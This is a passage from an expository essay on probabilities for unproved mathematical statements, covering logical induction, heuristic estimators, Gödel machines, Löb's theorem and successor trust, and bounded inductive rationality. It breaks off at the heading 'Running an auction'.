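Suppose a bookmaker offers you £1 now in return for a promise to pay her £1,000 if the 215-state machine ever halts. Ignoring the advantage of paying later, you should accept if you think the chance that it halts is below 1 in 1,000. Running the machine would give you little of the evidence you need, because it works through proofs blindly and could take longer than the age of the universe to reach even a fairly short contradiction.

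The history of similar systems is one source of evidence that ZF is consistent. Several logicians have proposed foundations for mathematics that turned out to be inconsistent, and usually someone noticed soon. Bertrand Russell reported a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system nine years after Frege published its first volume. Alonzo Church's 1932 system lasted three years before someone found a contradiction, and Willard Quine's 1940 system lasted two. Mathematicians have used Zermelo's axioms since 1908 and the full list of ZF axioms since the 1920s, far more heavily than any of these systems, and have found no contradiction. If ZF were inconsistent in the way Frege's system was, somebody would almost certainly have noticed, but a contradiction that appears only in proofs of a billion pages could have escaped everyone.

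Set theorists can also explain why the axioms should be consistent. They describe a universe of sets built up in stages, in which each set contains only sets from earlier stages, and the axioms seem to be true of it. Frege had no comparable picture. Set theorists have also studied much stronger theories without finding contradictions. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that halts only if one of these stronger theories is inconsistent. Any contradiction in ZF would also be a contradiction in the stronger theory, so an agent should be at least as confident that the 215-state machine runs forever as that the 493-state machine does.

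Most set theorists would probably accept the bookmaker's bet, but odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 would be hard to justify. The random model of the primes gives odds that large, but there is no similar model here, and people make mistakes about such matters. For example, in 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that even ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, then withdrew it within days when Terence Tao and others found an error.

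As in the earlier game about halting, the bookmaker has to pay you first, because no event would ever settle the bet in your favour. MacFie avoids this problem by considering only questions that an algorithm could eventually answer, since he thinks a bet on any other question may have no defined outcome.

The bookmaker should also have to produce an actual contradiction, not just a proof that one exists. If ZF is consistent, so is the theory that consists of ZF plus the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent". That theory proves that the machine halts, although it never does. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) explains that the theory may be about a number system with extra, "nonstandard" numbers, larger than all the usual ones, in which the machine halts after a nonstandard number of steps. So assuming that ZF is consistent isn't enough to rule out a false proof of halting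 in ZF itself. We have to assume a little more, for example that everything ZF proves about ordinary numbers is true.

### Whether a proof is better evidence

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted in 1993 that mathematicians around 2100 would publish papers announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999, and that they might accept such "semi-rigorous" results. Gödel thought that mathematicians have an "inborn abhorrence" of treating such arguments as more than suggestive.

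The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good reason to treat probabilistic evidence as inferior in kind to proof if their goal is true beliefs. They accept long proofs that few people have read, and these sometimes contain errors. A number that has passed forty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test is much more likely to be prime than a typical hundred-page proof is to be free of mistakes.

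One answer is that uncertainty builds up when results are combined. MacFie notes that mathematicians are used to combining any number of results without losing confidence. If a theory depended on 100,000 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99999, the chance that all were true would be only 37%. This counts against Zeilberger's example but hardly against Miller–Rabin, because forty rounds leave such a small chance of error that the total would be negligible even over a million uses.

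Kenny Easwaran argued in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that mathematicians value transferable proofs, which can convince an expert who reads them without trusting the writer. Suppose a paper offers evidence that a number is prime by listing ten bases for which it passes the Miller–Rabin test. In the worst case, a composite number passes for a quarter of all bases, so a dishonest writer could find ten in about forty attempts and leave out the failures. The reader can check each calculation but can't tell whether the writer picked the bases at random. Leaving out failed attempts doesn't weaken an ordinary proof, because the reader can check everything it depends on.

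Jeffrey Jackson replied in the same year that randomised arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. Readers can rerun the test with their own values, but they are then relying on their own experiment. The dispute is largely about what a mathematical community should publish. An agent that only wants to know whether a number is safe to use in its own key can pick the values of a itself, so Easwaran's objection gives it no reason to prefer a proof.

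His point does apply to claims such as Goldbach's conjecture, where someone can present the heuristic arguments on one side and leave out those on the other. There is also no agreed probability to transfer. MacFie mentions George Pólya's view that two equally expert mathematicians may weigh the same evidence differently.

### Making heuristic arguments precise

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for rules for arguments like the one that treats primes as random. They start from the common habit of multiplying the frequencies of two things when you have no information about how they are related. For example, one in four whole numbers is divisible by 4 and one in six by 6. Multiplying these gives an estimate that 1 in 24 is divisible by both, or 25 of the numbers from 1 to 600.

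The correct answer is 50. Every multiple of 4 is even, and one in three even numbers is a multiple of 6, so the right share is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The first estimate was a sensible default, and the argument about even numbers gave a reason to revise it. The correction to the model of Goldbach's conjecture worked the same way.

Christiano and his co-authors describe a hypothetical algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments and returns its best estimate based on those arguments. Unlike a proof, an argument can be undermined by a later one. They wanted the estimates to be consistent, so that the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates, and they wanted the estimator to ignore spurious arguments. No candidate they knew of met all their conditions, and they left it open whether any could. In 2024 they and two colleagues added the principle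 that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it has already been given imply that its estimate is too low, it should have given a higher one.

Part of the motivation for heuristic estimators was to understand the behaviour of neural networks, where proofs are usually out of reach and sampling may miss rare failures. A heuristic estimator only has to take account of the arguments it is given, whereas other methods aim to assign consistent probabilities to all mathematical statements at once.

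The approach depends on an argument existing whenever the default estimate is badly wrong. Neyman stated one version of this assumption in 2025 as a "computational no-coincidence" conjecture. For example, a random reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. Each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none do is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If none do, it seems there must be a reason in how the circuit works. The conjecture says, roughly, that every circuit with this property, whatever its size, has a short explanation that a fast algorithm can recognise, and that the same algorithm rejects every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

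If the conjecture is false, some circuits have this extraordinary property but no such explanation. An agent that relied on the default estimate would be wrong about these circuits, and no argument could correct it. But refuting the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could recognise the property directly, without an explanation.

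## Assigning probabilities to unproved statements

Suppose someone offers to sell you a ticket for 50p that pays £10 if a particular digit far along in π is a 7. If you think the chance is 10%, the ticket is worth £1 to you on average, so you expect to gain 50p by buying it. Working out the digit first would raise your average gain by only 45p, so if the calculation costs more than that, it is better to bet without doing it.

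This reasoning seems sensible, but it gives a probability of 10% to something that arithmetic already determines, and standard probability theory doesn't allow that. Savage raised this difficulty in 1967. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year that the problem is general, because it concerns whatever follows from your knowledge as well as the truths of logic. If you can see the clues of a sudoku, for example, the theory requires you to be certain of the solution.

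### Why probability theory demands certainty

The theory has three basic rules:

1. No probability is less than 0.
2. Every logical truth has a probability of 1.
3. If A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B).

Suppose A implies B. Then B can be true together with A or without it, and these cases exclude each other, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

If A implies B, probability theory requires you to be at least as confident of B as you are of A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so you have to be at least as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, its negation follows from the axioms, and the claim must have a probability of 0. Probability theory therefore rules out 10%, the natural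 guess for one of ten digits, but you can't tell whether the probability should be 0 or 1 until you calculate the digit.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by imagining a bookmaker. If you would pay 60p for a £1 ticket on the digit being even and 60p for a £1 ticket on its being odd, the bookmaker can sell you both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket will win, so she will pay you back £1 and keep 20p, even if she doesn't know the digit.

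But the argument also makes it irrational to pay 10p for a ticket on a 7 if the digit is really a 3, because that ticket loses in every logically possible case. The philosopher Ellery Eells considered this implausibly strict. The bookmaker can be sure of beating you just by knowing a mathematical fact that you haven't worked out.

### Possible as far as you know

Hacking's solution was to count only the possibilities that you can't yet rule out. A claim is possible for you if you don't know that it is false, and you can know some facts without knowing everything they imply. Paying £1.20 for both the even and odd tickets is still foolish, because you know that only one can win. Paying 10p for a ticket on 7 is acceptable until you learn that the digit is 3.

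The same change works for arguments based on accuracy instead of money. Suppose the penalty for each of your probabilities is the square of its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Giving 60% to both "even" and "odd" has a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the digit is, while giving 50% to both has a penalty of only 0.5. If the digit is a 3, giving 10% to "it is a 7" has a penalty of 0.01, and giving 0% has none. But as far as you know, the digit could be a 7, and then giving 0% has a penalty of 1, so neither probability is better in every case you need to consider. In 2018 the philosopher Robbie Williams adapted the accuracy argument in a similar way for people who aren't sure which logic is correct.

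I. J. Good suggested in 1950 that limited reasoners should meet a weaker standard than full coherence. He later wrote about probabilities that change through thinking alone. A chess player might give herself a 50% chance of winning, then analyse the position for an hour and raise that to 90% without observing anything new. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for changing probabilities, only describes how to respond to evidence that wasn't already certain.

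In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber used this kind of learning to explain how a theory can gain support from facts people already knew. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implies this drift. Garber treats "the theory implies the drift" as a separate claim, which can have a probability below 1 until somebody does the derivation. Suppose you gave the theory a 10% chance, and thought the derivation had a 50% chance of working if the theory was true and a 5% chance if it was false. Once the derivation works, the odds on the theory rise from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of about 53%.

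These proposals let you give the digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7. They also let you give it a 99% chance, as long as the probabilities of the other nine digits add up to 1%. Hacking's rule lets you give two contradictory claims a probability of 90% each if you haven't noticed the contradiction. To find out which probabilities are reasonable before we have a proof, we need some way to reward a reasoner for noticing patterns.

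### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. For each mathematical statement, there is a share worth £1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75p on day n means the reasoner gives the statement a 75% probability that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proved theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

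A trader is a strategy that produces orders to buy and sell shares each day, based on the prices so far. Its running time can grow only polynomially with the number of the day. To judge a trader on a given day, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every "world", meaning every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems published by that day. The fit is checked with simple rules, such as that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. Let V(n, w) be the value of the trader's cash and shares on day n if w is the real world. The trader exploits the market if V has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and the worlds considered on each day. A market that no trader exploits is a logical inductor.

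If a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50p, a trader can buy one every day. Once the theorem is published, each new share adds 50p to the trader's wealth in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the market. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarise the condition more loosely, saying that no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance should make unlimited profits. This is weaker than Ramsey and de Finetti's standard because it protects the reasoner only from bookmakers who can find their bets quickly.

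A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can't prove either A or B alone. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20p and ten in B at 30p, for £5 in total. When the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one set of shares is worth £10 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least £5. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays out only when a proof appears, where prices would measure the chance that somebody proves a statement. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement, that market would value both the statement and its negation at nothing, although one of them must be true. In a logical inductor, their prices add up to £1 in the long run.

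### A trader that bets on digits of π

Suppose that on each day n, traders can start buying shares in the claim that the 2ⁿ-th digit of π is a 7, and that each share costs 30p until a proof settles the claim. Known methods take at least roughly 2ⁿ steps to find the digit, which is too long for any trader on day n, but a trader can make money without knowing it.

The trader starts with £1. For every £1 it has, it sells half a share, receiving 15p and owing 50p if the digit is a 7. It waits for the proof before it bets on another digit. Its wealth grows by 15% if the digit isn't a 7 and shrinks by 35% if it is. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, ten bets will typically multiply its wealth by 1.15⁹ × 0.65, or about 2.3, and a hundred will typically turn its £1 into about £3,900. It can never lose more than the £1 it started with, because it never risks more than 35% of what it has.

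This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 30p. If the price were stuck at 5p, a similar trader would get rich by buying. At 10p, a trader gains only if it can find a pattern in the digits.

The digits have to be far into the expansion of π, because on day n a trader has time to calculate the n-th digit, and the price would then have to approach £1 or £0. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position in their sequence is a number with far more digits than anyone could write down.

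### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find suitable prices, whatever process publishes the proofs. For example, with one statement and one trader, the trader might buy 10 × (0.4 − p) shares at a price of £p, where a negative number means that it sells. The trader does nothing at 40p, so the algorithm sets that price. If the trader would buy at every price, the algorithm would charge £1, and the trader would pay £1 for something that can't be worth more. If the trader would sell at every price, the algorithm would set the price at £0.

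A trader's orders have to change smoothly with the price for this to work. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50p". A trader that bought at any price below 50p and sold at 50p or above would always win, because the statement would be true whenever it bought and false whenever it sold. But if its orders have to change smoothly, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do nothing at some price in between.

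With several traders, the price settles where their orders balance. Suppose one trader buys 3 × (0.1 − p) shares and another buys 0.5 − p, where p is the price in pounds and a negative amount is a sale. At £0.20, the first sells 0.3 of a share and the second buys it. If one in ten such statements is true, the first gains about £0.03 per statement on average at the second's expense. A trader that keeps making money can afford larger orders, which move the price towards the one it aims for.

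The full algorithm combines all possible traders:

1. It lists every polynomial-time trading strategy and includes the k-th one from day k.
2. For each strategy, it makes a version for every budget of £1, £2, £3 and so on. It scales down the orders of each version so that the version can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. It multiplies the orders of strategy k with budget £b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and adds up all the orders, as if a single large trader had placed them.
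4. It searches for prices at which this large trader can't gain more than £1/2ⁿ on day n in any world.

A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer about continuous functions guarantees that suitable prices exist, so the search always ends and the large trader can gain at most £1 in total. Suppose some strategy exploited the market. Its losses would be limited, so one of its versions would have a large enough budget to follow it without restriction. That version's gains would be unlimited, even after the algorithm multiplied them by a fixed fraction. All the versions together can lose at most the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, which is £2, so the large trader's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the £1 limit, so no strategy exploits the market.

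### What the prices learn

The price of each statement converges to a limit. If it kept falling below 40p and rising above 60p, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20p each time. The limiting prices also obey the rules of probability theory. They are £1 for statements the axioms prove and £0 for those they refute, and if one statement implies another, the first has a limiting price no higher than the second's.

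A computer could become certain of theorems by listing proofs and waiting. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program returns 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but its running time grows so fast that confirming this for input n takes until day 2ⁿ. On day n, the inductor has to price the statement "for input n, the program returns 0, 1 or 2". If the price were repeatedly below 90p, a trader could keep buying shares, waiting for the proofs and gaining at least 10p on each share. So from some day on, the inductor is almost certain of each statement by day n at the latest, however long the proof takes. This only requires that a computer can write down the statements quickly.

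Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he could trust new ones that he was unable to prove.

The reasoner also learns how statements are related. In the example, the prices of "it returns 0", "it returns 1" and "it returns 2" eventually add up to nearly £1, even while the reasoner does not know which is true. If exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, the prices in each group eventually add up to about £3.

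For a sequence of statements that looks random, the price approaches the frequency of true statements. For example, the price of the claim that a digit of π has a particular value approaches 10% for sufficiently remote digits. A sequence "looks random" if no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out infinitely many statements that are true more often or less often than the rest.

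If a logical inductor gives a probability of about 80% to infinitely many such predictions, and the share that is true approaches a limit, then that limit is 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where the share has no limit. Statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the statements in a group are true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each statement a 50% chance. But the tenth group contains a billion statements, and if they are all true, the reasoner will look badly calibrated even though 50% was the best probability it could give.

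### Statements that the axioms can't settle

If a statement is independent of the axioms, its price never approaches £0 or £1. Suppose the price kept falling towards £0. A trader could buy one share when the price dropped below 50p, another below 25p, another below 12.5p and so on, spending no more than £1 in total. No proof would ever rule out the statement being true, and if it were true, the total value of the trader's shares would grow without limit. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price never approaches £1.

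Garrabrant and colleagues also give a minimum distance between the probability and 0 or 1, which is larger for statements that a short program can print. The table uses the example of a logical inductor that learns from the ZF axioms of set theory, and the 215-state machine that halts only if ZF is inconsistent. It is based on the assumption that everything ZF proves about ordinary numbers is true.

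| Statement | Can ZF settle it? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is still running after 1,000 steps | Yes | Approaches 100% |
| The machine is still running after 2ⁿ steps | Yes, for each n | Close to 100% by day n, once n is large enough |
| The machine never halts | No | Settles somewhere between 0% and 100% |

The reasoner becomes confident that the machine will run for any length of time you name, but never becomes certain that it will run forever. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that belief in a generalisation should approach certainty as a reasoner sees more of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can meet this condition and also have consistent beliefs in the long run, so they gave up the condition.

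The final probability that the machine never halts could be 97%, which is too low for the reasoner to accept the bookmaker's bet on this machine, or even 3%. The criterion doesn't require the price of a true but unprovable statement to end up above 50p, because the traders who bought it will never profit from a proof.

The reasoner can become certain of something false if its axioms are false. If it learned from ZF plus the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent", it would eventually become 100% sure that the machine halts, even though the machine would keep running.

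### Right in the end

All of these results are about what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on the 23rd day are replaced with 0. The same is true if its prices are ruined on each of the first trillion days. An agent that has to act on one of those days therefore can't use the theorems to judge whether its probabilities are sensible.

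The trader that bets on digits of π shows how long "eventually" can be. Suppose the proof that settles a bet made on day n arrives on day 2ⁿ. If the trader waits for each result before betting again, it bets on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Even if each "day" lasts only a second, it gets its fourth result after 18 hours and its fifth after about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ seconds, a number with 19,729 digits. After four wins it would have only £1.75. A cleverer trader could make many small bets during each wait, but it still couldn't use its winnings until the results arrived.

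The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To price ten statements to the nearest penny by trying every combination of prices, it might have to examine 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, combinations. For each one, it has to check what the large trader would gain in up to 1,024 worlds. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of statements. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

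The algorithm therefore solves only part of Savage's problem. It explains how a reasoner could come to give a remote digit a 10% chance of being a 7 without calculating it. But Savage also wanted the theory to allow for the effort of thinking, and the algorithm doesn't choose which statements to think about or when to stop. Using it to decide whether to buy the 50p ticket would take a great deal of unnecessary computation, because it also assigns probabilities to every other statement in mathematics.

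Some philosophers have proposed standards that a limited agent could meet at a particular time. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Gaifman requires probabilities to be consistent with one another only within the limited set of statements the agent is considering. In *Bayesianism for Non-Ideal Agents* (2022), Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring model what an agent can infer with its limited cognitive resources, and apply the laws of probability only as far as those inferences reach. For instance, someone with time for only a few divisions should be certain that 82,717 isn't even, but needn't know that it is divisible by 181.

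These standards seem closer to what we can fairly expect of people. But an agent can meet them and still assign a strange probability to a remote digit of π having a particular value, since no short inference shows that 10% is better than 60%. Logical induction does lead to 10%, but it can't guarantee getting there by any particular date.

### Always about to press the button

An agent that relies on a logical inductor can make bad decisions even after its probabilities have settled. In Demski's example, a button is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. Suppose the agent also values free time today at 2 and doesn't care about free time later. Pressing the button today is worth 10. If the agent thinks it will press it later with probability q, waiting is worth 2 + 20q − 10, which is more than 10 if q is above 90%.

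Suppose the price of "I will press the button on some later day" stays at 95p. Waiting is then always worth 11, so the agent always waits and never presses the button, even though it keeps expecting to.

A trader can't keep selling a share every day for 95p to correct the price, because its possible loss would grow without limit. No event ever shows that the agent won't press the button later. In the plausible worlds where it eventually does, the trader owes £1 for each share, 5p more than it received. The trader has to stop selling at some point, and the price can stay where it is.

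A proof that the agent will wait forever would correct the price, but no such proof exists if the axioms prove only true statements. If there were one, the price would fall towards 0 and the agent would press the button, making the proved statement false. This is how an agent can end up in the situation that Demski conceded was possible.

The agent's beliefs about deadlines are much more accurate. For each n, running the agent's program for long enough would prove that it doesn't press the button between day n and day 2ⁿ, so the agent learns to expect this. It becomes nearly certain that it won't press the button before day 2ⁿ, but remains 95% sure that it will press it some day. These beliefs are consistent, because the axioms can't rule out a world in which it presses the button on a "nonstandard" day.

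If the button were worth pressing only within the next year, the agent would use the probability that it will press the button by then. Once the agent had learned to predict itself accurately, it could no longer rely on pressing the button later. Whenever it was going to miss the deadline, that probability would be low, so pressing the button today would be the better choice.

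## Choosing by track record instead of proof

An agent that can't work out which action is best needs a rule for when to act. It can be strict and act only when it has proved that an action is worthwhile, or it can be more relaxed, trying different methods of choosing and relying on those that have produced the results they predicted. The difference matters most for an agent that can rewrite its own program, because a bad change may also damage its ability to notice the mistake.

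### A machine that changes only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that follows the strict rule. One part of its software deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. Another part searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function, which accounts for the resources used by computation. It searches for a new program and a proof that switching to that program now has a higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds both, it switches to the new program, which can replace all of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

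If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching already includes any better program it would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every change the machine makes, however small, is better than waiting for an alternative. In his example, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry.

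Schmidhuber requires proof because testing can be impossible. If a program's value is the total reward it earns over the machine's life, the machine can test only one program, because the test takes its whole life.

The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it can't find the proof in time. People don't always wait for proof. Those who use RSA rely on a claim that nobody has proved, and programmers often adopt a new method because it ran faster when they tried it. So Schmidhuber seems wrong to argue that this limit needn't worry us on the grounds that humans couldn't do much with an unproved improvement either.

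Finding the proofs is also slow. The initial search tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With fifty possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets about 1 part in 10³⁴. If that program needs a million steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about 10⁴⁰ steps, or 3 × 10²³ years at a billion steps a second. The machine can speed up its search only after it has found a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

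### Trusting a successor with the same axioms

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem that this kind of agent would have even with unlimited time. Suppose the agent acts only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, it also has to conclude that the action really will achieve the goal.

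Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system of axioms proves "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it also proves S, even though the step from "provable" to "true" looks trivial. To see why, suppose the axioms prove this conditional for some statement S. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves lets us write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true".

1. If L is provable, then the axioms prove "if L is provable, then S". They can also check the proof of L, so they prove "L is provable". Together these give a proof of S.
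2. The axioms are strong enough to reproduce that reasoning, so they prove "if L is provable, then S is provable".
3. By assumption, they also prove "if S is provable, then S". So they prove "if L is provable, then S", which is L itself.
4. Because they have proved L, they can prove that L is provable. From this and L, they prove S.

If the axioms proved this for every statement, they would prove every statement, including 1 + 1 = 3. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that logics of belief have the same problem when they model agents that can reflect on their own beliefs, and proposes ways to avoid it.

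The agent could check each of its successor's proofs before allowing it to act, but it would then gain much less from building a successor. The agent could also use stronger axioms than its successor. An agent that adds the axiom "everything the original axioms prove is true" can trust a successor that has only the original axioms. But each generation then has to use weaker axioms than the one before, so an agent that starts with ten such additions can have at most ten generations of successors.

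Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some strange technical ways around this. One uses an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next. In their example, an agent using the first system has to believe that ZF contains a contradiction, so it would expect the 215-state machine to halt. They did not suggest that a sensible agent should reason like this.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver adds a notion of what an agent is entitled to assert, which is weaker than truth. His systems can verify their own soundness in this weaker sense, and an agent can use them to approve a successor. But the agent then proves only that it may assert that the successor will achieve the goal, so it still has to decide whether that is good enough. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches similar results for agents that maximise expected utility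 rather than requiring proof.

The Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle whenever the value of a change depends on later changes that the new program will make based on proofs. It may sometimes avoid the obstacle because it only has to show which of two programs is better, not how good either is. Schmidhuber suggests it could easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its search is worth the brief interruption.

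### Promises and records

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can choose well without proving that any action is good. In each round t, the agent picks one of a finite number of options and states an estimate e(t) of its reward. It then receives the actual reward r(t), which is between 0 and 1.

A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward h(t). The agent has a list of hypotheses that it is willing to consider, such as all the rules that a computer can apply within a certain time. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational, relative to this list, if it meets two requirements:

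1. It doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of e(t) − r(t) over all rounds so far may be positive for a while, but it must eventually stay below any positive number you name.
2. It has a good reason for every hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. It rejects a hypothesis in a round when h(t) is greater than e(t). If it does this infinitely often, it must also test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of r(t) − h(t) over the tests, must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

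Suppose a hypothesis always promises a reward of 0.8. If following it always earns 0.7, its record falls by 0.1 with each test and reaches −10 after a hundred tests, so the agent can keep rejecting it. If following it always earns 0.8, its record stays at 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be at least 0.8. Because the agent mustn't overestimate, it also has to earn at least 0.8 on average, whether or not it follows this hypothesis.

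Choosing whichever method has earned the most in tests, without using promises, can favor a worse method, as Oesterheld and colleagues explain. Suppose you are offered 0.2 or 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 or 0.9 in even rounds. One method always takes the larger number. Another does the same unless some number is above 1/2, in which case it takes the smallest such number. If you test the first method only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, they earn 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse method looks better. With promises, the better method can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. It always earns what it promises, so you can't keep rejecting it.

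### The sure 0.6 and the digit of π

Oesterheld and colleagues' main example is a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. As in Savage's bet on π, standard decision theory requires you to calculate the digit first, which is probably intractable. If you can't predict the digit better than a coin toss, that option is worth 0.5, so the 0.6 is the better choice.

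Their theory supports this answer only for an agent that faces such choices repeatedly. Suppose that in each round t you choose to receive either the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π or a sure amount, which alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. Assume that nobody with your computing power can predict these digits, and that half of them are 1s. The table shows how the requirements together limit what you can do.

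| What the agent has to satisfy | The worst it can still do in the long run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't overestimate | Take the digit when the sure amount is 0.6 and the sure amount when it is 0.3 | 0.40 |
| It also covers the hypothesis "take the sure amount", which promises that amount | Always take the sure amount | 0.45 |
| It also covers hypotheses that say "take the digit" and promise slightly less than 0.5 | Take the sure amount when it is 0.6 and the digit when the sure amount is 0.3 | 0.55 |

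The ban on overestimating barely restricts the agent, because an agent that always estimates 0 can choose as badly as it likes. The hypothesis that recommends the sure amount has a record of exactly 0, however often the agent tests it, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6 and 0.3 in alternate rounds. Under the ban on overestimating, the agent must then earn at least 0.45 on average.

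A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 earns 0.5 on average when tested, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent therefore can't keep estimating less than 0.49 either. The same argument applies to 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. In the long run, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.6 when the sure amount is 0.6, and approach at least 0.5 when the sure amount is 0.3. The agent can earn that much only by choosing correctly in nearly every round.

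If the sure amount is always 0.6, as in the original example, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.7 always promises more than the agent expects to get, so the agent has to keep testing it forever. But the tests can become rare enough that an agent testing in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only twenty tests in the first million rounds, losing an average of 0.1 on each. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by about 0.2, which gives the agent a good reason to reject it.

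### An offer that pays only if you decline it

Some choices cause trouble even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 1/2 or accept an offer. The offer pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the guaranteed 1/2, and pays 0 otherwise.

An agent that knows every logical truth and chooses deterministically knows what its own program will do. If it knows it will take the sure 1/2, it also knows the offer is worth 1, so it should accept the offer instead. If it knows it will accept the offer, it also knows the offer is worth 0, so it should take the 1/2. In both cases, choosing the better option would contradict what the agent knows it will do, so no such agent can always choose the better option here.

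Oesterheld and colleagues' agent avoids this problem when it faces the offer repeatedly. The hypothesis "take the sure 1/2" promises 1/2, and following it always yields 1/2. The agent must therefore earn at least 1/2 on average. Because the offer yields 0 whenever the agent accepts it, the agent has to take the sure 1/2 in nearly every round. Each time the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends the offer and promises 1, that hypothesis's record drops by 1.

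Learning theorists use "regret" for the difference between what an agent received and what another option would have paid, and they often require an agent's average regret to fall to zero. A deterministic agent can't achieve this here. If it declines the offer, it gets 1/2 when the offer would have paid 1, and if it accepts, it gets 1/2 less than the other option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by not saying what an option would have paid if the agent had taken it.

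An agent could reduce its regret to zero by choosing at random in a way nobody can predict. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this, and they give an example where minimising regret lowers the agent's earnings. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option A. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. If the agent always chooses A, it earns 0.75, but B would have paid 1, so its regret is 0.25. If it always chooses B, it has no regret because both options pay 0.25, but it earns only a third of what it would have earned by always choosing A.

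### Running an auction

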